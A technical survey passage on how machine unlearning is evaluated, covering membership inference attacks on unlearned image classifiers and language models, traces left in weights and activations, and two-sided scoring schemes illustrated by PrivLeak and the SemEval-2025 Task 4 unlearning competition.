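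An attack on the unlearned model and the efficacy test can produce very different results. Suppose an aggressive method raises the loss on forgotten texts to 5.0 and the loss on unseen texts from 3.0 to 4.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout. An attacker with the unlearned model compares 5.0 with 4.8 and can tell the two kinds of text apart with a probability of only 0.61. The efficacy test compares 5.0 with 3.0, the loss on unseen texts before unlearning, and the probability rises to 0.998. The method has badly damaged the model, but the losses on forgotten and unseen texts are now so similar that the attacker has difficulty identifying which texts were forgotten.

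RULI also differs from U-LiRA in which examples it attacks. Hayes and colleagues chose random images from one class for U-LiRA. For RULI, Naderloui and colleagues first find vulnerable images, which the original model memorized so strongly that an ordinary membership attack identifies them with high confidence. They then mix these with less memorized images in a forget set and attack only the vulnerable ones. RULI doesn't assume that the distributions are normal.

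Their comparison on CIFAR-10 includes Scrub, which pushes a classifier's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, and ℓ1-sparse, which removes small weights and then trains on the retained images. The table gives the attack's accuracy and the share of forgotten images it catches when it may wrongly flag 1 percent of the unseen ones. Random guessing would score 50 and 1 percent:

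| Unlearning method | Attack | Forgotten images attacked | Privacy: accuracy | Privacy: share caught | Efficacy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | U-LiRA | random, one class | 53.8% | 1.1% | – |
| Scrub | U-LiRA | vulnerable | 62.8% | 8.6% | – |
| Scrub | RULI | random, one class | 53.3% | 1.7% | 65.1% |
| Scrub | RULI | vulnerable | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% |
| ℓ1-sparse | RULI | random, one class | 51.7% | 1.4% | 65.6% |
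| ℓ1-sparse | RULI | vulnerable | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% |

Most of the improvement over U-LiRA comes from the choice of images, since the two attacks do about equally well on random images. The two tests need to be separate, as the results for ℓ1-sparse show. An attacker learns little from the unlearned model about which images were removed, yet the model behaves very differently from a retrained one on the vulnerable images.

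A high efficacy score shows that two models differ, but an evaluator has to look at the direction of the difference to tell whether the unlearned one has removed too much or too little. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, a retrained model classified 59.5 percent of the forget set correctly, compared with 57.5 percent after unlearning with ℓ1-sparse, 65.0 percent with Scrub and 81.0 percent with NegGrad+, the classifier version of GradDiff. NegGrad+ had clearly removed too little on average, although an average can hide individual images on which a method removed too much.

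Naderloui and colleagues also tested small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, on forgotten sequences of seven tokens. After gradient ascent or NPO, both with retain training, the efficacy test was 85 to 90 percent accurate. In the worst case for gradient ascent, the privacy test identified 54 percent of the forgotten sequences while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others.

### Uneven leakage

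Naderloui and colleagues classed only 627 of the 25,000 CIFAR-10 images they examined as vulnerable, so a randomly chosen forget set contains few of them. The privacy attack's AUC on vulnerable images was 0.57 when Scrub removed them alone and 0.74 when it removed them together with well-protected images. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that an update averaged over a mixed batch is too weak for the strongly memorized images. Sorting the batches by degree of memorization reduced the leakage, but a developer would have to estimate memorization first, which takes a lot of computation.

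The same methods can also make a model misclassify strongly memorized images that the developer wants to keep. The retrained model classified 96 percent of these images correctly, while the unlearned models classified only 45 to 81 percent correctly, even though their accuracy across all retained images stayed above 94 percent.

Some social groups can be more vulnerable than others. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied phone numbers in the Enron emails, where Houston's area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times and Allentown's, 484, only once. They unlearned three sets of emails: a random set, the same set with every area code changed to 484, and a set that already contained rare codes. The first two sets differ only in their area codes, so any difference in leakage between them must come from how rare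 the codes are.

They report leakage with PrivLeak, a score that is zero when a membership attack does as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained one. Positive values indicate under-removal and negative ones over-removal. With an attack based on loss, the results were:

| Forget set | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, gradient ascent | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
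| Random emails | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.060 | −0.562 |
| Same emails, rare area code | 0.283 | 0.140 | 0.242 | −0.430 |
| Emails with rare codes | 0.340 | 0.127 | 0.172 | −0.464 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that minority data leak at least 20 percent more in most of their tests. In GPT-2, the gap exists both before and after unlearning, so much of it comes from the original training, and unlearning fails to correct it. In Llama 2, gradient ascent overshot on all three sets, and the rare data leaked less than the random data, probably because the model had memorized the rare data more strongly and the same amount of unlearning pushed it less far past the retrained model. This pattern has exceptions, such as the emails with altered area codes, which overshot more than the random ones after NegGrad+. Rarity therefore makes under-removal more likely, but it does not reliably increase leakage when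 a method removes too much.

The outcome also depends partly on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 models that unlearned the same image and differed only in the order they processed the data in. U-LiRA usually gave a high probability that the image had been in the training data, but it was wrong about ten of the models. A person whose photograph a company deletes may therefore be exposed in some runs but not others.

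Unlearning can expose people who never asked for deletion. After NegGrad+, U-LiRA's confidence about membership rose for nearly 70 percent of the retained images. Some of this exposure would occur even with perfect removal. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) removed a random tenth of an image classifier's training data by retraining, and many of the remaining examples still became easier to identify. The general reason, according to *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), is that how strongly a model memorizes an example depends on the rest of its training data. The paper warns that an attacker could request deletions chosen to expose a particular person. Evaluators therefore need to compare the exposure of retained examples after unlearning with their exposure after retraining before blaming the unlearning method.

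### Doubts about membership tests on language models

A membership test assumes that a model trained on neither the forgotten nor the unseen examples would respond similarly to both. If the two sets differ in subject, date or style, the test may detect that difference rather than the effect of training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that "blind" attacks, which don't use the model at all, can do far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks.

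Such a difference can make a perfect removal look like over-removal. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example chooses easier comparison texts, with a mean loss of 2.5 instead of 3.0. A retrained model still has a mean loss of 3.0 on the forget set. The forgotten text then has the lower loss in only 24 percent of pairs, so the AUC is 0.24 even though the removal is perfect. Harder comparison texts would instead conceal real over-removal.

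Some unlearning studies are open to this objection. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) compares questions about forgotten scientific claims with unrelated questions from another source, which could differ in difficulty even before unlearning. Running the same attack on a retrained model helps, because that model would also have an AUC of 0.24. Wei and colleagues therefore measure leakage relative to the retrained model's AUC rather than 0.5.

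Evaluators can also choose better comparison data. Naderloui and colleagues drew their forgotten and unseen sequences at random from the same collection. For their images, they checked that a classifier without access to the unlearned model could hardly tell the two groups apart; on CIFAR-10 it was right 52 percent of the time. For pretrained models, Wang and colleagues use data processed just before and just after a checkpoint was saved. Both sets come from the same distribution, but the saved model was trained only on the first. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also search the training corpus for each supposedly unseen text, because a text that the model was trained on would make the comparison unreliable.

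U-LiRA and RULI largely avoid the problem by comparing models' responses to the same example, but they require a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues could apply U-LiRA to PaLM 2 only because the additional training involved just 1,300 examples, and Naderloui and colleagues say that such attacks may be impractical for large commercial models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that strong attacks can succeed on pretrained language models, but only with substantial computation. When an attack that uses little computation fails on a large model, it may therefore have failed because it is weak.

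This limitation matters less for severe over-removal. If the loss on forgotten texts is far above that on any comparable text, even a simple attack that flags high loss will find them. Moderate over-removal on a few unusual examples is much harder to detect without shadow models, and a developer without the resources to train them has little basis for saying that it has not occurred.

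## Traces in weights and in answers to unrelated questions

Even if the loss on forgotten texts looks normal, an observer may find evidence of the removal in answers to unrelated questions, in the weights, or by comparing the model before and after unlearning. With the Challenger model, the observer might learn that someone altered the model, that they removed knowledge of the accident, or that the training data contained some other document, which nobody asked to delete. Only some of this evidence points to over-removal.

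### Detecting that someone altered a model

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell an unlearned language model from the original. They used RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, then asked both versions of each model the same questions. One classifier received the text of an answer, which a separate model had converted into a list of numbers. The other received the activations from which the language model computes its logits.

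Unlearned models often write incoherently about WMDP questions, so detection is easy there. The harder test used unrelated questions from MMLU and from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The table gives the text classifier's accuracy in percent after RMU, where guessing would score 50:

| Model | Classifier trained on | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP only | 95.5 | 51.8 | 55.2 |
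| Llama-3.1-8B | half WMDP, half MMLU | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Yi-34B | half WMDP, half MMLU | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

A classifier trained only on WMDP answers probably learned to spot incoherence, which doesn't help with fluent text. When MMLU answers were added to its training data, it also detected differences that a reader would miss. After RMU, for example, Yi-34B still answered a question about clustering algorithms correctly and gave a sensible explanation.

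NPO was much easier to detect. On Zephyr-7B, the text classifier was right 99 to 100 percent of the time on every kind of question, which *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* attributes to a general decline in the model's answers. After RMU, the classifier was right only 54 percent of the time on the same model's MMLU answers. RMU was far easier to detect from activations, with accuracy generally above 90 percent on unrelated questions.

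Even 54 percent accuracy may be enough for an observer who can collect many answers. If that figure reflects a real difference, and errors are independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 1,000 answers would be right about 99 percent of the time.

Chen, Pal and colleagues also conclude that larger models are easier to detect, but the evidence is thin because each of the four models comes from a different family. Qwen2.5-14B, at 76.9 percent on MMLU according to the results site Wizwand, was slightly harder to detect than the smaller Llama model.

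To locate the trace, they collected activations from answers to 3,000 MMLU questions, used singular value decomposition to find the direction in which these varied most, and compared the two versions' activations along it. After NPO, the activations shifted in the final layer. After RMU, the activations shifted in earlier layers instead (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and layers 13 to 15 in Yi-34B). RMU had changed the weights in those layers directly, so someone with access to a model's activations may be able to tell roughly where the developer intervened.

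### Why a trace does not prove over-removal

These classifiers learned to tell an unlearned model from its original, and they can use any consistent difference between the two. A perfectly retrained model would also fail this test, because it would start from different random weights and so have very different internal activations. Since a difference from the original is not a fault in itself, only a difference from the retrained model can show over-removal.

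Traces in the weights are even weaker evidence, because weights can change without affecting behaviour. Many networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. If a developer doubles every weight leading into such a unit and halves every weight leading out of it, the network gives the same output for every input. Anyone with the old weights would notice the edit, even though the model has lost nothing. Ordinary training also leaves evidence, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) states.

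A fairer experiment would add two controls: the original model after further training on harmless text, and a retrained model. If the classifier flagged the first control as often as the unlearned model, it would be detecting editing in general. If it could also tell the unlearned model from several retrained ones by their answers, that would be evidence of faulty removal.

Even without such controls, the NPO result is still a sign of over-removal, because the model's answers became worse on subjects unrelated to the target. The activation result for RMU shows only that the model was edited. Ko and colleagues found that RMU does damage neighbouring knowledge, but the evidence for this is wrong and incoherent answers, not shifted activations.

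### Footprints in face recognition

The size of a trace can also mislead. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) altered a face recognition model so that it would no longer match photographs of chosen people. The model converts each photograph into 512 numbers and counts two photographs as a match if their numbers are similar enough. The original model had never trained on any of the 1,000 people it was to forget, yet it matched 91 percent of the pairs that showed the same person, at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000. Retraining without someone's photographs would therefore not stop the model from recognizing them, so the developer has to deliberately remove more than retraining would.

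The paper defines an edit's footprint as the distance it moves the similarity scores of people whom the model should still recognize. The footprint adds together the shift for pairs that show the same person and the shift for pairs that show different people. An observer who knows the original model's usual scores can measure it without knowing whom the developer chose. Three of the methods compare as follows:

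| Method | Footprint | Same-person scores | Retained people identified in a strict search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | – | 90.2% |
| Hard dispersion | 0.015 | closer together | 93.3% |
| Extended CosFace | 0.018 | closer together | 95.1% |
| Orthonormal frame | 0.102 | more spread out | 69.4% |

Hard dispersion pushes apart the most similar photographs of a forgotten person. Extended CosFace treats each forgotten photograph as a separate person, and the orthonormal frame assigns each one its own fixed direction. Hard dispersion and extended CosFace left a footprint because they made retained people easier to tell apart. The orthonormal frame left one because it made retained people harder to recognize, and its footprint grew to 0.24 when the number of people to forget rose to 5,000. An observer can detect an edit from either change, but only the loss of recognition is damage.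 The damage also depends on the model. On a large transformer, the orthonormal frame lowered identification of retained people by less than two percentage points.

Some methods leave traces in how the model treats the forgotten people. Centroid push, for example, moves the model's representation of each photograph away from the average for that person. After this was done, 26.5 percent of pairs showing two different forgotten people counted as matches, at a threshold meant to allow 0.01 percent. The original model, which had never trained on these people, made almost no such errors. This is over-removal, and it could help an observer pick out the forgotten people as a group. The effect disappeared when there were 5,000 people to forget.

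### Identifying the removed question

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested whether an observer can find the exact question a language model has unlearned. Their test, FUMA, consists of 258 versions of Llama 2 7B, most of which unlearned a single question and answer. Some questions are about TOFU's invented authors and others are about real public figures. The observer receives a model and a list of candidate questions, knows that exactly one is the target, and ranks them without seeing the answers.

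The researchers unlearned with GradDiff and used an adapter, a small set of additional weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The main comparison covers 101 models with five candidates each:

| Evidence | Access it requires | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-4's reading of the answers | text | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | output probabilities | 19.8% |
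| Change in loss since unlearning | output probabilities of both versions | 49.3% |
| Gradient size outside the adapter | weights | 32.7% |
| Gradient size | weights | 40.5% |
| Ratio of adapter to base gradients | weights, with the adapter separate | 99.0% |

With 101 models, the standard error at chance is about 4 percentage points, so neither the text nor the loss on the question gave any usable information. Deepak and colleagues suggest that loss varies too much between questions, while gradients respond to a sharp local bump that unlearning leaves in the loss.

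The ratio works so well for a more specific reason. A layer with an adapter turns an input x into Wx + BAx, where W holds the fixed weights and A and B are the adapter's small matrices. Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a single token, the gradient for W has size |d| × |x|, and the gradient for B has size |d| × |Ax|. Dividing the second by the first gives

|Ax| / |x|

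The term |d|, which depends on how badly the model predicts the text, cancels out, so the result depends on how strongly the adapter responds to the question. An adapter trained repeatedly to suppress one question will probably respond most strongly to that question, whatever the model then writes.

The attack hardly weakened as the list grew. With 1,000 candidates, it still ranked the target first 98 percent of the time. Another test used no prepared list. The attack first narrowed the search to the three most suspicious topics, then searched the questions within them. It found the target among 2,878 possibilities for 27 of 30 models.

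These conditions strongly favour the observer. Each model trained for 600 passes on its target, because shorter runs tended to leave the original answer intact. A developer removing thousands of documents would make far fewer passes over each. The developer could also add BA to W before release, which removes the separate adapter without changing the model's outputs. An observer who had the original weights could subtract them to recover BA. Without those weights, the observer would have to rely on something closer to the plain gradients, which succeeded only 33 to 41 percent of the time.

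Deepak and colleagues found that adapter size made no difference and infer that the attack would also work on models unlearned without an adapter. That doesn't follow, because an adapter of any size can still be separated from the base weights. They acknowledge that this case is untested.

FUMA shows that a model can reveal the target of a deletion, but most of its results provide little evidence about over-removal. An adapter that perfectly reproduced a retrained model's answers would also respond strongly to the question it had learned to change. A rise in loss is also weak evidence, because a retrained model would usually have a higher loss on the deleted question than the original model. The most likely sign of overshoot is a sharp bump in the loss at target questions. Before unlearning, the loss curved no more sharply around these questions than around others, but afterwards it curved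 more sharply by 0.24 standard deviations on average. A retrained model should have no bump at a question it never saw, but FUMA includes no retrained models to check this.

When a whole field is removed, the model's outputs alone may reveal more about what was removed. Chen, Pal and colleagues used statistics such as the entropy of a model's output to predict whether a question belonged to the forget set, and were right more than 70 percent of the time.

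### Leakage about data that stay in the model

Someone who can compare a model before and after unlearning can learn more than from either version alone. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) used such comparisons to identify deleted examples. More recent work uses them to target people who never asked for deletion.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who requests a deletion and queries an image classifier before and after it. For any photograph, the user measures how much the probability of the correct label changes. The classifier has memorized the photographs that stay in its training data, so its confidence in their labels might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. On a photograph it never saw, its confidence might fall from 0.80 to 0.60, because the deletion removed some of the examples it generalized from. A small change therefore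 suggests that the photograph stayed in the training data.

When classifiers were retrained without 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, this attack was right 91 percent of the time on one type of classifier and 94 percent on another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures may be too high. On the second classifier, retraining lowered accuracy on unseen photographs from 81.3 to 67.1 percent, far more than the loss of so few images should cause, so the two training runs may have differed in some other way. The results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, are more convincing. There, retraining lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the attack was still right 82 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for an attack on either model alone.

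Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, trained a classifier to sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen ones from the sum and the difference of the two probabilities. They compared it with an older membership attack that uses only one model. The table shows the percentage of retained CIFAR-10 images that each attack recognized as training data:

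| Unlearning method | Older attack, original model | Older attack, unlearned model | New attack, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 80.3 | 92.9 | 96.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.1 | 88.0 | 92.4 |
| Scrub | 80.6 | 87.7 | 89.4 |

These percentages don't count false alarms, so an attack that called every image a member would score 100. The paper also reports 90.9 percent elsewhere for what appears to be the same test as the 92.9. The order of the methods matters more here than the exact values. Exposure was highest after retraining, the procedure that defines correct removal, and Xue and colleagues likewise found their attack weaker after approximate unlearning. They explain that approximate methods disturb the model's predictions on retained data, which makes them harder to tell apart from predictions on unseen data. This kind of leakage is therefore not a sign of over-removal, and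 damage to the model can even reduce it.

Deleted text can leak in the same way. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) combines a model's predictions from before and after unlearning to extract answers about TOFU's fictitious authors. The original model alone yielded 7.0 percent of the answers. Combining both versions yielded 12.0 percent after exact retraining but only 7.3 percent after gradient ascent, which had reduced the model's general utility by more than half. Comparing against the damaged model helped the attacker less, but the original model still contained the text.

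The formal definition of unlearning concerns an observer who receives only one model, so these results don't contradict it. They show that meeting the definition gives no protection once the observer also has the earlier version.

### When detectability does harm

Detecting an edit does little harm if the developer has announced it, and a company that removes hazardous biology from a model will usually want to publicize what it removed. The trace doesn't show that any knowledge remains, but *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* warns that it may help an attacker choose which of several models to target when trying to recover knowledge.

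Some developers want unlearning to leave a trace. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a model unlearn its answers to a few secret prompts so that its owner can later recognize a copy, and the mark survives moderate further training. A border agency that relies on face recognition would also have good reason to check whether someone had altered its model to hide certain people.

The harm is greatest when the deletion request is itself private, as with a patient's record. The harm to the patient is the same whether the evidence of the deletion came from over-removal or from an adapter the developer forgot to merge, but the remedies differ. The developer can correct over-removal by training towards a retrained model's behaviour, whereas evidence in the weights requires merging the adapter or withholding the weights.

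Neither remedy protects people whose data stay in the model, because exact retraining exposes them too. To protect them, the developer has to limit comparisons between versions, for instance by withdrawing the old one or returning labels without probabilities. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, left Xue and colleagues' attack little better than guessing, but it also lowered accuracy on unseen images by 33 to 43 percentage points. Fu and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, was a better compromise. Withdrawing the old version doesn't prevent comparisons if the developer has already published its weights, because anyone may have kept a copy.

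## Scores that penalize deviation in both directions

A developer who trusts a score that improves with every drop in leftover knowledge has no reason to avoid the damage described so far. A two-sided metric provides a reason, because it is best at a reference value and gets worse on either side. The simplest ones are the absolute difference between an ordinary measurement of the unlearned model and the same measurement of a retrained model.

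### Gaps from a retrained model

*Learning with Unlearning* compares methods by the absolute gap in forget accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained one. If the retrained classifier labels 70 percent of the forget set correctly, an unlearned model that gets 60 percent right and one that gets 80 percent right both have a gap of 10 points.

The average gap extends the idea to several scores. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, use four: the share of the forget set that the classifier gets wrong, the share that a membership attack classifies as unseen, the classifier's accuracy on retained images, and its accuracy on new images. They average the absolute differences between these scores and the retrained model's. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) still uses such an average as its final score.

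Fan and colleagues removed a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, first choosing them at random and then searching for the tenth that was hardest to unlearn. The table gives some of their results in percent. Fine-tuning means further training on the retained images alone, and SalUn trains selected weights on wrong labels for the forget set:

| Forget set | Model | Forget set wrong | Forget set taken for unseen | Retained images right | New images right | Average gap |
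|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Retrained | 5.28 | 12.86 | 100.00 | 94.38 | 0 |
| Random | Fine-tuning | 5.08 | 10.96 | 97.46 | 91.02 | 2.00 |
| Random | SalUn | 1.48 | 16.19 | 99.98 | 93.95 | 1.89 |
| Hardest | Retrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 94.66 | 0 |
| Hardest | SalUn | 0.96 | 96.43 | 99.98 | 94.03 | 24.51 |

On the random forget set, fine-tuning and SalUn have almost the same average gap for different reasons. Fine-tuning mostly lost accuracy on the images it was supposed to retain. SalUn kept that accuracy but differed from the retrained model in both directions on the forget set. It misclassified fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained model did, but the attack classified more of them as unseen.

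The hardest forget set consists of images that a model can easily classify after training on the rest of the data. The retrained model therefore labelled all of them correctly, and the attack classified none of them as unseen. After SalUn, the attack classified 96.43 percent of them as unseen. This would be almost perfect removal under a residual-only metric, but it is a large error when measured by the gap from the retrained model, which is 96.43 points. The other three gaps are all below one point, so the average of the four is only 24.51. A reader who sees only that average can't distinguish one large error from four moderate ones.

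A score can also use a retrained model without being two-sided. Tang and Khanna measure how far unlearning moves a model from its original value towards the retrained model's, as a fraction of the gap between them, and cap the result at 1. On the MUSE test of verbatim news text, the original model scored 58.4 and the retrained one 20.8, a gap of 37.6. GradDiff scored 4.9 and gradient ascent 0.0, so they moved 1.42 and 1.55 times that gap, but the cap gives both the same full marks as the retrained model. Tang and Khanna report a separate two-sided privacy score, but their overall unlearning score does not include it.

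### PrivLeak

That privacy score is PrivLeak, which Lee and colleagues introduced in MUSE. It applies the same idea to a membership inference attack and keeps the sign:

PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

The retrained model's AUC replaces 0.5 as the reference in case the forgotten and unseen texts already differed. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5 and 5. In MUSE a low AUC means that the model still recognizes the forgotten text, so negative values indicate under-removal and positive ones over-removal. The table shows results on news, with the AUC that each score implies, given the retrained model's AUC of 0.47:

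| Model | PrivLeak | Implied AUC | Factual recall, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Task vector | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.8 |
| NPO with output penalty | −95.8 | 0.02 | 45.4 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| NPO alone | 24.4 | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 105.8 | 0.97 | 40.5 |
| GradDiff | 108.1 | 0.98 | 27.3 |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Here it changed almost nothing. The output penalty applies to the retain set.

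The scale is asymmetrical. The lowest possible value is −100, while the highest depends on the retrained model's AUC. It is 113 if that AUC is 0.47, but only 67 if it is 0.6. Because PrivLeak is calculated by dividing by this reference AUC, the same shift in AUC produces different scores on different datasets. A shift of 0.2 gives a PrivLeak of 43 when the reference is 0.47 and 33 when it is 0.6.

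### SemEval-2025 Task 4

Two-sided scoring was tested publicly on a large scale in an unlearning competition at SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), who organized it, report in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* that it drew more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. They trained two versions of the open model OLMo, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, until both had memorized 1,387 documents. These were invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real Wikipedia biographies. About half of each kind belonged to the forget set and the rest to the retain set.

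The teams developed their methods on part of the documents and submitted code, which the organizers ran on documents they had held back. If the teams had submitted finished models instead, the organizers would have had to give them those documents. The organizers feared that a team might then train a fresh OLMo on the retain set alone and score highly without unlearning anything.

Each entry received three scores:

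- The task aggregate combines twelve results. For each kind of document, the organizers tested whether the model could continue a text and answer questions about it, in both the forget set and the retain set. They subtracted the forget-set results from 1 and took the harmonic mean of all twelve, which is zero if any one of them is zero.
- The membership score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|. It is 1 when the attack can only guess and 0 when the AUC is either 0 or 1.
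- The utility score is accuracy on MMLU.

The final score is the arithmetic mean of these three. Only the membership score is two-sided, since the task aggregate keeps rising as a model reproduces less of the forget set.

The membership score needs no retrained model, and it stays the same if a researcher reverses the AUC scale. But it assumes that the right AUC is 0.5. One team measured an AUC of 0.46 for OLMo before the organizers' additional training, which would give a membership score of only 0.92. For the invented documents, the organizers could have built a reference with little compute by training OLMo on the retain set alone. But their attack used the Wikipedia biographies, which were already in OLMo's original training data.

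They also required the larger model's MMLU accuracy to stay above 0.371, 75 percent of the 0.494 it scored before unlearning. This minimum was meant to exclude methods like gradient ascent that score well by destroying the model's usefulness. The smaller model had no minimum because its accuracy was already close to chance before unlearning.

The table gives the five best official results for the larger model. Below them are an excluded entry and two standard methods as listed by Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*:

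| Entry | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (excluded) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
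| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

Agrawal and Huang's team, SHA256, would have won without the minimum MMLU accuracy. To find the layers that recall facts, they disturbed the model's representation of a person's name and tested where restoring the original activations brought back the right answer. The first six layers mattered most, so they trained only those, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The model did very well on the task aggregate and the membership score, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 0.275, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Agrawal and Huang suspect that the method made too many updates because the organizers' dataset was about twice as large as the public one.

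Compared with AILS-NTUA, SHA256 gained a combined 0.184 on the task aggregate and membership score and lost 0.168 on MMLU. In an ordinary average, this small net gain outweighs the loss of nearly all the general knowledge that MMLU can detect. Gradient ascent would also have beaten Mr. Snuffleupagus, whose model kept almost all of its MMLU accuracy. SHA256 came second in the smaller-model competition with the same approach. The top five entries there scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU, too close for the utility score to be used to separate them.

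A fixed minimum excludes the worst cases but invites teams to stop just above it. Ramakrishna and colleagues found that MMLU scores formed one cluster above the threshold and another below it, and suspected that teams had tuned their methods accordingly. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) multiplies the scores instead. It first rescales utility so that guessing counts as zero:

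rescaled utility = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

It then multiplies this by a forgetting score, so a model that can only guess gets zero however much it has forgotten. A rough version for SemEval multiplies the average of the task aggregate and membership score by rescaled MMLU accuracy. This gives AILS-NTUA 0.22, Mr. Snuffleupagus 0.10, SHA256 0.03 and gradient ascent 0.01, a sensible order without any cut-off. But the paper's forgetting score for dangerous knowledge rises as accuracy falls, so only its treatment of utility is suitable for a two-sided evaluation.

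### A nearly perfect score from two bad models

ZJUKLAB, which came second, tried to reach the balance point by combining two adapters with opposite errors. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both adapters for the larger model with NPO, retain training and an output penalty, changing only the settings. One adapter removed far too much and the other removed too little.

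They then merged the adapters in three steps. They kept the largest 80 percent of the changes in each adapter, chose the dominant direction of change for each weight, and averaged the changes that agreed with it. The first three rows of the table come from the team's own tests and the last from the organizers' run:

| Model | Task aggregate | AUC | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
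| Over-removed | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Under-removed | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.480 | 0.806 |
| Merged, official run | 0.944 | – | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

The merged model from the team's own tests scores close to ideal on these measures. It reproduced little of the forget set, the attack did no better than chance, and MMLU accuracy hardly fell. But when Xu and colleagues asked for the email address of an invented person in the forget set, the model answered "6 6 6" and kept repeating the digit. It gave the same reply when they asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They suggest that repetition was an easy way to lower the training loss, and that the model repeated a digit because the invented biographies are full of numbers.

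They also wrote 50 common-knowledge questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", in the same form as the forget questions. The model's score on these fell from 0.88 to 0.35. It still gave the correct birth date for a person in the retain set, so a check limited to familiar examples could easily have missed the damage. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not detect it either.

A membership score of 0.997 is compatible with all this because the attack compares how well the model predicts two sets of texts and does not use the model's answers. In the official design, both sets are Wikipedia biographies, so the score would not cover the invented email addresses that produced "6 6 6".

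The balance was also fragile. The same procedure scored 0.048 with the organizers' private documents, which Xu and colleagues attribute to differences between the datasets. Even in their own tests, the final score fell from 0.806 to 0.244 when they replaced the three-step merger with a simple linear one. Under a two-sided metric, endless suppression no longer improves the score, but developers can still tune a model to score in the middle of the scale on one dataset.

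### When the score hides the direction of the error

The official membership score of 0.048 could come from two opposite results, because solving 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5| = 0.048 gives an AUC of either 0.024 or 0.976. An AUC of 0.976 would mean the model still predicts forgotten biographies much better than unseen ones, while 0.024 would mean it predicts them much worse. Ramakrishna and colleagues took the low score to mean that the information "was not completely removed".

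The other results suggest over-removal. In the official run, the model answered none of the questions about the forget set correctly and reproduced almost none of its text. In the team's own tests, the over-removed model had a task aggregate similar to the official run's and an AUC of 0.022, while the under-removed model had a far worse task aggregate and an AUC of 0.818. With an AUC of 0.976, the official model would have to have kept more of the forget set than the under-removed one while showing almost none of it. This is possible, but the low value is more likely.

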